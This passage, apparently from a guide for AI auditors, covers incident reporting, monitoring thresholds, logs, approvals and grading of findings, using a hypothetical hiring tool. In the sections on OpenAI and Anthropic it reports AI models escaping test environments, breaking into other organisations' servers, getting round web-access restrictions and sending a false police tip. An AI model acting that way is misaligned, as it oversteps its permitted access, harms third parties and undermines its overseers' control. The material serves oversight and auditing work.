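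A July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models is hard to fit into California's definition, because nobody died or was injured and the target was another company's servers. During an internal cybersecurity test, the models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

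Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the same incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. An auditor checking a decision not to report therefore has to assess it separately for each jurisdiction.

### The dispute over near misses

If a recruiter notices the faulty ranking during a trial, before it has influenced any decision, the supermarket has had a near miss. The supermarket should record it in the register, but Article 73 would not require a report. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how incidents are defined. The EU and the OECD define them by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" events. California's clause on deception is a partial exception among the laws because it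 can apply before anyone is harmed.

Dixon and Frase, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, would make it mandatory to report all incidents and near misses. Near misses can reveal a fault while there is still time to correct it. Other high-risk industries routinely monitor them, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Wider reporting could also expose harms that seem trivial individually but are serious in total. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning for authorities among the purposes of the Commission's draft guidance, and reporting near misses would serve that purpose by alerting authorities before harm occurs.

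The main objection to requiring companies to report near misses is the workload. Companies would have to write many more reports, and authorities would have to read them, perhaps by hand. There is also no agreed line between an ordinary error and a near miss. A recruiter who overrides a poor ranking may have prevented discrimination or may simply have disagreed with the software. Fines for unreported near misses would also give companies a reason to stop looking for them.

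The case for recording near misses internally is much stronger than the case for reporting every one to authorities. An internal entry takes little effort and preserves the evidence. A duty to report only specified dangerous events, such as a model escaping its test environment, would avoid most of the paperwork and still cover the cases that authorities most need to know about.

Auditors should be suspicious of incidents labeled "near miss". In hiring, the label often means only that nobody has looked for harm. For each entry with that label, the auditor asks what evidence, beyond a lack of complaints, shows that no applicant lost a chance at a job.

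### Cruise: a report that arrived on time

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles on 3 October. At meetings with officials that day, Cruise staff played a video that they intended to show the dragging, but didn't mention it aloud. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it. The department said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, and that it received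 the full version ten days later. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, required a written report within one day of such a crash and an update after ten days. In its consent order of September 2024, the regulator recorded that Cruise's report and update had also left out the dragging. Cruise paid a penalty of 1.5 million dollars under the order. Two months later, in an agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a fine of 500,000 dollars.

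An auditor would find the failure by comparing the first report with what staff already knew that morning. Comparing only the dates would have shown little wrong. Permission to send an incomplete report, such as the one in Article 73, covers facts the company is still looking for, not the worst fact it already has on file. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had set out to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards the regulators. An auditor can record the omission without settling the question of intent. The video is a weaker defence than it sounds, because playing it in a meeting leaves no record of what the officials saw. The auditor should look for the central facts in writing.

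The crash met the US definition because it involved an automated driving system and sent a pedestrian to hospital. Under the AI Act, her injuries would count as serious harm to health, but Article 73 would not apply because the Act leaves road vehicles and certain other products almost entirely to their own sectors' laws.

### Anthropic: incidents found months later

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by contrast had records of what its models had done, but found several incidents only when it went back and searched those records. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

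The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each session, but missed others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside research organisation, and found that they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

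The seven months between the January incident and its discovery matter more to an auditor than the size of the final search. The first search failed because its list of sessions was incomplete, which an outside request happened to reveal. An auditor would check for such gaps by comparing the list of transcripts with a separate record of every test that had network access. They would also want a person to check a random sample of the sessions that the automated scan had cleared, especially because one of Anthropic's own models did part of the review.

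The September conclusion also covered only severe cases. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe ones. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

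In one of these actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The tip was marked as spam, which is decent evidence that it did no harm. For the other cases, an auditor would want confirmation from the affected organisations, because Anthropic can't tell from its own transcripts what happened on someone else's server.

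The false tip doesn't appear to meet any of the legal definitions, though it could count as a near miss under the AI Incident Database's wider one. It led to none of the four harms in the AI Act. California's clause on deception doesn't fit because it concerns a model deceiving its own developer, and Claude misled the police. Anthropic's disclosure therefore looks voluntary, and an auditor who wanted to criticise the two months would need a criterion from the company's own policy.

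The argument that OpenAI's similar incident was reportable in the EU makes Anthropic's four break-ins harder to dismiss. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Anthropic's count of its break-ins had already risen from three to four between July and September.

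## What auditors check in monitoring plans and logs

The fault with career breaks ran for 29 days before a recruiter noticed it by chance. The purpose of a monitoring plan is to find such faults sooner. Most of the plan's measurements come from the logs, and an auditor can also use the logs to check whether anyone took those measurements.

### From a measurement to a change in the tool

Six things have to work in turn, and a gap in one can make the rest useless. For the hiring tool, the plan and the auditor's tests could look like this:

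| Link | Entry in the plan | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of CVs in which the tool drops or misreads a job, for all applicants and for those with career breaks | Whether this number would have risen during past incidents |
| Frequency | Every Monday, for the week before | Whether a dated result exists for each week |
| Threshold | 20 errors among all applicants | How soon a serious fault would reach it |
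| Recipient | A named manager, with a deputy | Whether a test alert reaches that person, also in August |
| Deadline | First look within one working day | Time between the alert and the first recorded action |
| Result | A correction or a written reason for none, and an update to the risk file | Whether the tool or the risk file changed after past alerts |

The choice of measure deserves the most time. The supermarket's monthly comparison of men and women, for example, doesn't cover career breaks.

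The last link is easy to neglect, because by then the alarm has stopped. Punzi and colleagues ask how monitoring results get back into risk management, and how lessons from logged events reach the developers. If the risk file rated the misreading of career breaks "unlikely" in January and still does in December, nobody carried the March incident into it. (Once staff confirm an alert, they work from the incident response plan.)

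### What the AI Act requires

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and where relevant the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. Makers of regulated products and some financial institutions may build these elements into a monitoring plan they already have under other laws, if it protects people equally well.

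artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows that the Act originally gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans and a list of the elements every plan must include, which would have given auditors a standard to check plans against. The EU has since dropped the binding template. The 2026 amendment describes the replacement as voluntary only in its preamble. The article refers to "guidance, including a template", and still directs companies to use the template if they merge their plans.

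The main provision on logs, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article sets a concrete minimum only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes. An auditor of the hiring tool can instead pick an old ranking and try to explain it from the log.

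Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, and deployers must do the same for theirs. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is short for an audit. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year may find logs only from July onwards, and so can't recalculate anything from the spring. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left from January to search. Since the provider must keep its documents for ten years, the auditor can end up with a complete monitoring plan and no data to compare it with.

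The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the supermarket itself to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions, so the auditor reads those first. If they contain only "monitor for unusual results", the supermarket's monitoring will probably be just as vague. If the supermarket has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend the tool. The supermarket's plan gives the head of recruitment much more discretion than this.

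Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. Article 72 and the reporting duty in Article 73 formally apply already but have little effect until the high-risk rules begin.

### How long a threshold takes to catch a fault

Nothing in these articles tells a provider where to set an alert, so the auditor has to work out whether a threshold is any good. Suppose the tool processes 500 applications a week and misreads 2% of the CVs, and staff find every error by comparing the CV with what the tool extracted. That makes 10 errors in an average week. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

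√(np(1 − p)) = √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1,

where n is the number of cases and p the error rate. A common rule puts the alert three standard deviations above the average. Here that is 10 + 3 × 3.13 = 19.4, so the alert fires at 20 errors.

If a fault doubles the error rate to 4%, the average rises to 20 errors a week, and each week has about a 53% chance of reaching the threshold. If the rate stays doubled, the average wait for an alert is 1/0.53, or about two weeks.

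Of the 500 applicants, 50 have a career break. This group averages 1 error a week, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the same rule gives an alert at 4 errors. When the group's error rate doubles, the count reaches 4 in only 14% of weeks. The expected delay is therefore about seven weeks, and there is a one-in-seven chance that a whole quarter passes without an alert. The alert for all applicants would take much longer to detect a fault confined to this group, because the fault raises the average total only from 10 errors a week to 11. At that rate, it would take more than two years on average for a weekly total to reach the alert level of 20.

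| What staff count | Alert at | Chance of an alert once the rate doubles | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 cases, weekly | 20 errors | 53% per week | 2 weeks | 6 years |
| 50 subgroup cases, weekly | 4 errors | 14% per week | 7 weeks | 1 year |
| 50 subgroup cases, weekly | 3 errors | 32% per week | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 200 subgroup cases, every four weeks | 10 errors | 28% per four weeks | 14 weeks | 10 years |

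The rule of three standard deviations gives the small group slower alerts and more false ones. Monthly totals give fewer false alarms but double the delay. Lowering the weekly threshold to 3 errors seems the better choice here. It would produce about four false alarms a year for each group, or about 40 for ten groups of this size. At half an hour each, that is 20 hours of work a year.

The delay before an alert also depends on the size of the fault. If the tool began to misread 20% of the CVs with career breaks, the alert at 4 errors would almost certainly fire in the first week. If the error rate only doubled, the tool would misread one more CV a week in this group, or about seven more before the alert. A supermarket might accept that many extra errors before an alert, but a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients should not.

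For each subgroup, then, an auditor should ask:

- Does the group have its own threshold, and who decided which groups get one?
- What size of fault does the organisation want to catch, and within how many weeks?
- How many cases do staff actually check? If they check only 50 of the 500, the count for all applicants is as slow as the one for the subgroup.
- Where does the "normal" rate come from? If the tool has always misread 8% of CVs with career breaks, an alert that looks for a change from 8% won't fire. Staff also have to compare the groups with one another.

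### What monitors miss

These calculations depend on someone having chosen to count the right kind of error, and often nobody has. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with only 13.7% in other cloud services.

The gap may be partly due to the services' age, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools built for other kinds of cloud service, and they were less varied. For every 100 incidents that monitors reported, there were about 26 distinct monitors, compared with 74 elsewhere. Users often had to report some problems themselves, including invalid outputs from the model.

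The figure covers cloud services, so it doesn't directly apply to a hiring tool. The share of detected incidents caught by people could well be higher there, because a wrong ranking looks like a right one and causes no error message. The study also counts only incidents that a person or a monitor caught, so its total excludes faults that both missed.

Of the incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms. Missed incidents therefore seem to be a bigger problem than needless alerts, at least in these services. An auditor can make the same count for the supermarket by sorting the year's register entries by whether an alert or a person first reported the incident. For each incident that a person reported first, the auditor asks which measure should have caught the fault and whether the company has since added it.

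### Where alerts and logs fail

Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for developers of AI recruitment systems. The questions have no pass marks, and the paper demonstrates them only on a simplified example, but those on logs are specific enough for an auditor to borrow. Several concern what the log contains:

- Does each entry include the time, the model version and the processing stage, so that someone can reconstruct what happened?
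- If the tool calls another company's model, does the log record the call and that model's version?
- Does the log keep borderline cases, such as an applicant ranked just below the cut-off?
- Does it show that each check in the monitoring plan took place, and with what result?

Auditors also check who receives alerts and how, which alerts can wait for a periodic report, and how much time passed between the first warning in the log and the tool's suspension.

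Forty false alarms a year are manageable, but a company that monitors 300 small groups with the alert set at 4 errors would get about five false alarms a week. Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing sensitivity and workload to get harder as systems grow. Signs of overload in the alert records include thirty alerts closed in the same minute, or the same three-word explanation every time. The auditor samples closed alerts and examines the underlying cases to check whether the alerts should have been closed.

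Auditors check for suppressed alerts, which never reach the manager's inbox. Someone may have muted an alert during maintenance and forgotten to turn it back on, or raised the threshold because colleagues complained about too many alerts. The auditor applies the plan's original rule to the raw log and lists every week in which an alert was due. If the rule gives six alerts for the year and the manager received four, the settings history may explain the difference. Muting an alert can be reasonable, but the record should show who approved it, why, and until when.

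The log may also be incomplete, which the auditor can check by comparing the number of rankings in it with the number of applications the supermarket received. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the company would detect an unauthorised change or deletion, and whether an attempt to tamper with the logging system would trigger an alert. Routine deletion can also remove records before an investigation ends, especially if a fault takes seven weeks to trigger an alert and months more to investigate. The auditor therefore compares the retention period with the slowest detection on record.

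A log entry without a model version is nearly useless for finding a cause. The timeline of the career-break fault began with the release of a new version on 2 February. If the log had not recorded that release, a reader could not have told whether the drop in the rankings came from the new version or from a change in who applied. Buscemi and colleagues want version records complete enough to reproduce an earlier state of the system. An auditor can test this by loading the version named in an old entry, submitting the same CV, and comparing its rank with the one in the log.

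The test gets harder when the hiring tool relies on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may update at any time. The Act entitles the tool's maker only to fairly general documentation about the model, while the detailed version goes to the AI Office and national authorities. If the maker wants notice of every new version, it has to require this in the contract.

Even complete logs may be split between two companies. The software company has the scores and the versions, while the supermarket has the overrides, the complaints and the names of the people it hired. Neither company alone can tell whether applicants with career breaks were less likely to get a job. In Ferrario's hospital case, the provider's version history would have lacked the changes that the hospital's own engineers made. The auditor picks ten job applications and follows each through both companies'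 records, which is possible only if the records share a reference number.

Sharing data would also speed up detection. If ten employers each had 50 applicants a week with career breaks and reported errors to the software company, the company would have 500 cases a week to watch, and the expected delay in detecting a fault common to all of them would fall from seven weeks to two. Article 72 allows for data from deployers but doesn't specify what they must send or how often, so the auditor looks for those terms in the contract.

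### The privacy objection

A log detailed enough to explain every ranking holds the CVs and scores of thousands of people, most of whom the supermarket never hired. It may reveal illnesses or pregnancies behind their career breaks, and its record of overrides lets managers monitor how each recruiter works. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. Removing names gives limited protection, because a list of employers and dates often identifies a person. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that recover identities from supposedly protected data.

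Much of what auditors need, such as software versions, thresholds, alerts and weekly error counts, reveals little about any applicant, and a company can keep it for years. Counts for very small groups are an exception. Punzi and colleagues ask developers whether they log full content or only metadata, such as time and version. Auditors can't tell from metadata alone that the tool dropped a job from a CV, so a sensible compromise is to keep full content for flagged cases and a random sample, and only metadata for the rest.

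Applicants may also need these records, since someone who suspects discrimination will struggle to prove it if the employer has deleted the ranking. This is a reason to keep individual records for as long as a person can bring a claim, but not indefinitely, and to strictly limit and log access to them.

Bias checks can require sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity when comparing error rates between ethnic groups. The EU AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. In 2026 the European Union extended this to deployers, again only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who arrives after the deletion can't repeat the comparison, so the company should keep a record of the method and the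 group totals.

The privacy objection is strong against logging everything about everyone, and the EU AI Act supports it by letting data protection law change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. But the objection doesn't justify leaving version numbers out of a log. Auditors should report excessive logging as well as gaps. To check for it, they ask how long the company keeps each kind of data, then search for entries older than that.

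## What auditors check in records of responsibility

An auditor can tell from the hiring tool's log that a new version started on 2 February and that applicants with career breaks then dropped in the rankings. The log doesn't record who approved that version, what they knew about it, or who could have refused. To find that out, the auditor needs responsibility charts, approvals, minutes, contracts and complaints. People sign most of these documents routinely, and hardly anyone reads them closely until something has gone wrong.

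### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table of tasks and posts. Buscemi and colleagues tell assessors to look for a "RASCI" chart, which shows who does each task (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), who supports the work, who is consulted and who is informed. A provider can use the chart to meet the accountability element of Article 17, and any organisation can use it as evidence for the ISO/IEC 42001 control on roles, A.3.2.

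The auditor looks for tasks that have no accountable post or have two. Even official examples can assign a task twice. A sample table in AESIA's *Quality management system guideline* proposes a post for each of the other twelve elements of Article 17. It gives risk management to the chief data officer or the system's owner, but the text three pages later prefers a chief risk officer. If a company copied both, each officer could assume that the other was in charge.

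Next, the auditor asks the people in the chart what they are responsible for, without showing them the chart, and compares their answers with their job descriptions, where AESIA wants responsibilities recorded. The chart alone is weak evidence. NIST's mapping of its own framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 links the single outcome of clear, documented roles to seven items in the standard, including resources, competence and awareness.

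### Who approved a past release

The auditor picks one past release and works back to the person who approved it. Suppose the software company's policy lets only the head of quality approve a version that changes how the tool scores applicants. A product manager approved the version of 2 February, on Friday 30 January at 16:52. The auditor checks three things:

- Authority: the head of quality was on leave, and a signed note from before the holiday names the product manager as deputy. This is in order.
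- Information: the testers saved their report at 18:30, more than an hour and a half after the approval.
- Independence: the product manager led the team that wrote the new version, and so approved their own work.

The testers may have passed on the results by phone that afternoon, so the auditor asks whether any message from the time confirms it. The lack of independence is harder to justify. AESIA recommends that testers and developers belong to different teams, whatever the size of the company. The playbook that NIST publishes with its framework suggests the same, partly because people who have spent months on a product are reluctant to stop it.

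An approval can be a formality even when the right person gave it at the right time. To find out, auditors can ask the approver which test result would have made them refuse. Auditors can also check whether anyone delayed the releases with the worst results.

The AI Act doesn't require a named person to approve each release. Its closest requirement is that the EU declaration of conformity include the name and function of the person who signs it. Auditors therefore usually judge release approvals against the company's own policy.

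### Risks that someone accepted

Article 9 of the AI Act requires someone to judge whether the risk that remains after every precaution is acceptable, but it does not specify who.

To check this record, the auditor picks a risk that the company accepted about a year ago. Suppose the software company's product director signed a note in January 2026 accepting the risk that the tool misreads career breaks. The note describes this as "unlikely", includes an estimate that 2% of applicants have such a break, and sets a review for July. In January 2027 the auditor asks for the July review and finds none. The March incident had already shown that "unlikely" was wrong, and the tool's data showed that 10% of applicants had a break. The director has since left, and their successor has never seen the note.

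The missed review clearly breached the note. The wrong estimate is a more serious weakness, because a review that only renewed the signature would not have corrected it. An expiry date on each risk acceptance helps, since the company then has to decide again or stop relying on it. The auditor also checks that the signatory was senior enough for the size of the risk. Rejected applicants bear most of this risk, and the director had no personal reason to revisit it.

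Providers of the largest general-purpose models can commit to stricter rules through the EU's voluntary code of practice. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories define risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw a model whose risks they find unacceptable. An auditor would compare the date of the criteria with the date of the decision, and would expect a strong justification if someone loosened the criteria in the week before a release.

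### Change records and committee minutes

As with incidents, the auditor looks for unrecorded changes by starting from the tool's own log and checking each change against the company's records. Suppose the log shows 12 new versions and 31 settings changes in a year, and the company can produce records for all the versions but only 22 of the settings changes. The other nine may be trivial, or one of them may have doubled the weight given to recent experience.

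Each record should include a judgement, with reasons, on whether the change was a "substantial modification". AESIA wants a person or a chain of people to be responsible for updating the documentation, and wants the updates to be as detailed as the original. The auditor also reads the year's changes together, because several adjustments to the scoring, each too small to count as substantial, can add up to a different tool.

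Minutes of oversight committees are often worded too politely to be useful. For example, "The committee noted the report" records no decision. The auditor therefore picks one item and asks for the papers, the time they were sent, the attendance list, a record of any disagreement, and proof that someone carried out the agreed action. If members received 180 pages the evening before a half-hour meeting with twelve items, they probably didn't read them. If a committee has never sent anything back, the submissions may all have been good, but the auditor should check what it approved.

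### How long the records last

*Article 18* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep these documents available to the authorities for ten years: the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation, changes approved by a notified body, the notified body's decisions, and the declaration of conformity. The list doesn't mention release approvals or committee minutes by name, but a provider that makes them part of its quality system would find it hard to argue that the rule doesn't cover them. The rule doesn't apply to the supermarket's own approvals and minutes.

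The ten years run from the day the system goes on the market, so an approval signed in the ninth year may have to be kept for only one more year, unless the approved change was large enough to create a new system. Article 18 also doesn't mention earlier versions of a document, and without them nobody can establish what an approver was shown. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that the code of practice has signatories keep all previous versions of their model documentation for ten years.

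To test whether the company keeps its records, the auditor asks for the approval of the oldest version still in use. Common reasons for failure are that the approval was given in a chat that the company deletes after 90 days, or was in a mailbox that was deleted when its owner left.

### Whether human overseers can do the job

From December 2027, the supermarket must assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable them to do, including understanding the tool's limits, staying alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregarding its output, and stopping it.

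A training certificate is evidence of attendance, but auditors also look for competence. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. To test this, the auditor can give a recruiter old applications in a test environment, plant ten faulty rankings, and count how many the recruiter catches. A recruiter who catches all ten could still miss up to about a fifth of such faults, at 90% confidence, and people look harder when they know they're being tested. The auditor also compares the date of the training with the date the recruiter started using the tool.

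Auditors should be careful about which article they cite when a recruiter fails the test. The Act's general duty on AI literacy already applies, but the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex softened it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of a breach of that duty, but it will be much better evidence of a breach of the oversight rule once that rule applies. There are still few agreed methods for such tests, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the relevant standards as under development.

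The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter and easier to check. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum. If the second confirmation regularly comes two seconds after the first, the second person is probably not checking the match.

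### Staff concerns and complaints from outside

The auditor first checks the statement of applicability to see whether the organisation has excluded A.3.3, the ISO/IEC 42001 control on reporting concerns. The Cloud Security Alliance describes this statement as the auditor's main view of a company's controls.

If there is a channel for raising concerns, the auditor follows several from receipt to reply and checks whether each one went to someone other than the person it was about. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but a recruiter who sees an odd ranking may not know whether it is a breach.

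If 400 recruiters raise no concerns through the official channel all year, that is weak evidence that they had none, so the auditor asks a few of them where they would raise one. The recruiter who emailed a colleague on 3 March, for example, had a concern but didn't use the channel. With suitable confidentiality, the auditor also checks what happened to people who did use it, such as whether the supermarket renewed their contracts.

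Auditors test separately whether people outside the company can complain. Buscemi and colleagues ask whether "users" can contest an outcome, but for a hiring tool "users" could mean only the recruiters. ISO control A.8.3 fits better because it covers reports from outsiders. The auditor reads a real rejection letter and tries to complain using only the information in it. The Act will require the supermarket to tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. It requires a description of complaint mechanisms only in fundamental rights assessments, which an ordinary supermarket does not have to carry out. Those assessments are mandatory for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. However complaints arrive, the auditor asks how many changed a decision and who had the power to change it.

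### Each company relies on the other

The software company's manual tells customers to "monitor outcomes in their own organisation", while the supermarket's AI policy relies on "the supplier's continuous bias testing". Each document relies on the other company for checks, which is easy to miss when reading either one alone. The auditor therefore compares them in a table, with one task per row, and asks both companies for the latest result of each task.

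| Task | Who does it, according to the software company | Who does it, according to the supermarket | Who did it last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair software crashes | Software company | Software company | Software company |
| Compare men and women in the top group | Supermarket | Supermarket | Supermarket, in nine months of twelve |
| Compare applicants with and without career breaks | Supermarket | Software company | Nobody |
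| Compare the rankings with who got the job | Supermarket | Software company | Nobody |

This gap can easily arise under the law. AESIA describes monitoring as structured mainly around the provider, but the provider relies partly on data from its customers, who monitor according to the provider's instructions. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider faces more legal risk than the customer, because a sentence in a manual isn't enough to fulfil its monitoring duty. A supermarket that followed vague instructions has a reasonable defence under the AI Act, but not under equality law, which binds it as an employer.

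The Act's amended articles, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, require a provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components, covering information, technical access and other help. They don't require one between provider and deployer. The auditor can still recommend a contract that settles who is responsible for what, with one owner for each task and a date by which the supermarket sends its hiring results. If a contract already exists, the auditor picks one promise in it, such as notice of every new model version, and asks for the last three notices.

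A deployer can also take over the provider's role without either company noticing. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank applicants. The chatbot's maker must then hand over documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. If it had, the supermarket would have all of a provider's duties without the documentation. The quickest way for auditors to find out whether the roles have changed is to check invoices and talk to a few recruiters.

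### Blame without power

Any of these records can make someone take the blame without giving them any control. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is on the NIST playbook's reading list, compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because when an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame for something they barely controlled. A matrix puts recruiters in this position if it makes them "accountable for fair shortlists" but they can't see why the tool ranked candidates as it did.

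Auditors can also test whether the people named as responsible have the power to act. NIST's playbook includes a question about whether the person who receives a concern has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" the AI. For each accountable post, the auditor can check the person's login, the information they receive, the hours they have for the task, and whose permission they need. The auditor can then ask them to halt the tool in a test environment. The code of practice for general-purpose models similarly has signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk among oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

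This addresses Elish's concern better than Ben Green's. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. A recruiter with a working stop button still won't press it if the faulty ranking looks normal. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

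Auditors can ask for the record of the supermarket's decision to buy the shortlisting tool, who signed it, and what evidence they had that recruiters would notice the tool's mistakes. If recruiters missed faults planted as a test, a control that makes them accountable for fair shortlists is badly designed. The supermarket should move that responsibility to whoever chose the tool and can withdraw it.

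## How findings are ranked by severity and followed up

If the supermarket's auditor reports thirty findings, the head of recruitment can't deal with all of them in one week. A severity grade shows where to begin. In many schemes it also determines how soon the company must act and whether a regulator is told about the problem, which gives the company a reason to dispute the grade.

### What a finding has to contain

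Before grading a finding, the auditor has to work out the criterion, condition, cause and effect that GAO asks for. For the late register entry, the criterion is the two-day rule, and the two dates establish the condition. Suppose the cause is that nobody had shown the recruiters the register. The effect is that the head of recruitment heard about the fault a week later than they could have. A tenth of the 500 weekly applications come from people with career breaks, so about 50 more of these applicants went through the faulty ranking in that week.

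Without the cause, a reader can't tell a slip from a fault that will return. Without the effect, "a week late" sounds trivial.

The shared Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) has the most detailed rules for writing findings. Its *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) tell auditors to use the words of the requirement, avoid subjective terms, and trace the evidence to a document or interview, a job title, a date and a place. A potential problem counts only if what the auditor observed makes it reasonably likely. When several requirements fit, the auditor cites the one that gives the highest grade.

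The Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a group of regulators and manufacturers, designed the original grading scheme. Its *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012) shows badly worded findings alongside improved versions. One badly worded finding, "The scheduled internal audit must be conducted", is an instruction. The improved version records that the company had no documented procedure for internal audits.

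### Severity of the incident and severity of the finding

Companies grade incidents by their actual or potential harm, while auditors grade findings by how badly a control has failed. The two scales often share labels, such as "high" and "critical", and people confuse one scale with the other.

If the software company has no incident response plan, the finding is serious even if the company has never had an incident, because nobody would know who is allowed to withdraw the tool when a fault appears. The auditor may also have nothing to report after a severe incident, such as serious harm to a patient, if the hospital had a good plan and staff followed it.

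Managers who confuse the severity of a finding with the severity of an incident tend to argue that a finding is minor because nobody got hurt. An auditor can respond by asking how the same gap would have affected the worst incident in the company's own risk file.

### Major and minor nonconformities

Certification bodies grade nonconformities as major or minor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and all others are minor. According to a note to the definition, significant doubt that effective process control is in place, or that products and services will meet their requirements, can indicate a major nonconformity. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement or issue can also add up to a major one if they show that the system as a whole has failed.

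Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has fixed any major nonconformity and addressed its cause. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the company's plan for doing so.

Auditors of AI management systems grade findings as major or minor, as auditors of other management systems do. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, has clauses on special audits, suspension and appeals, but no separate clause on grading.

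### Likelihood and impact

Internal auditors usually grade findings by risk. They commonly score the likelihood of harm and its impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. The organisation decides which resulting scores count as low, medium or high risk.

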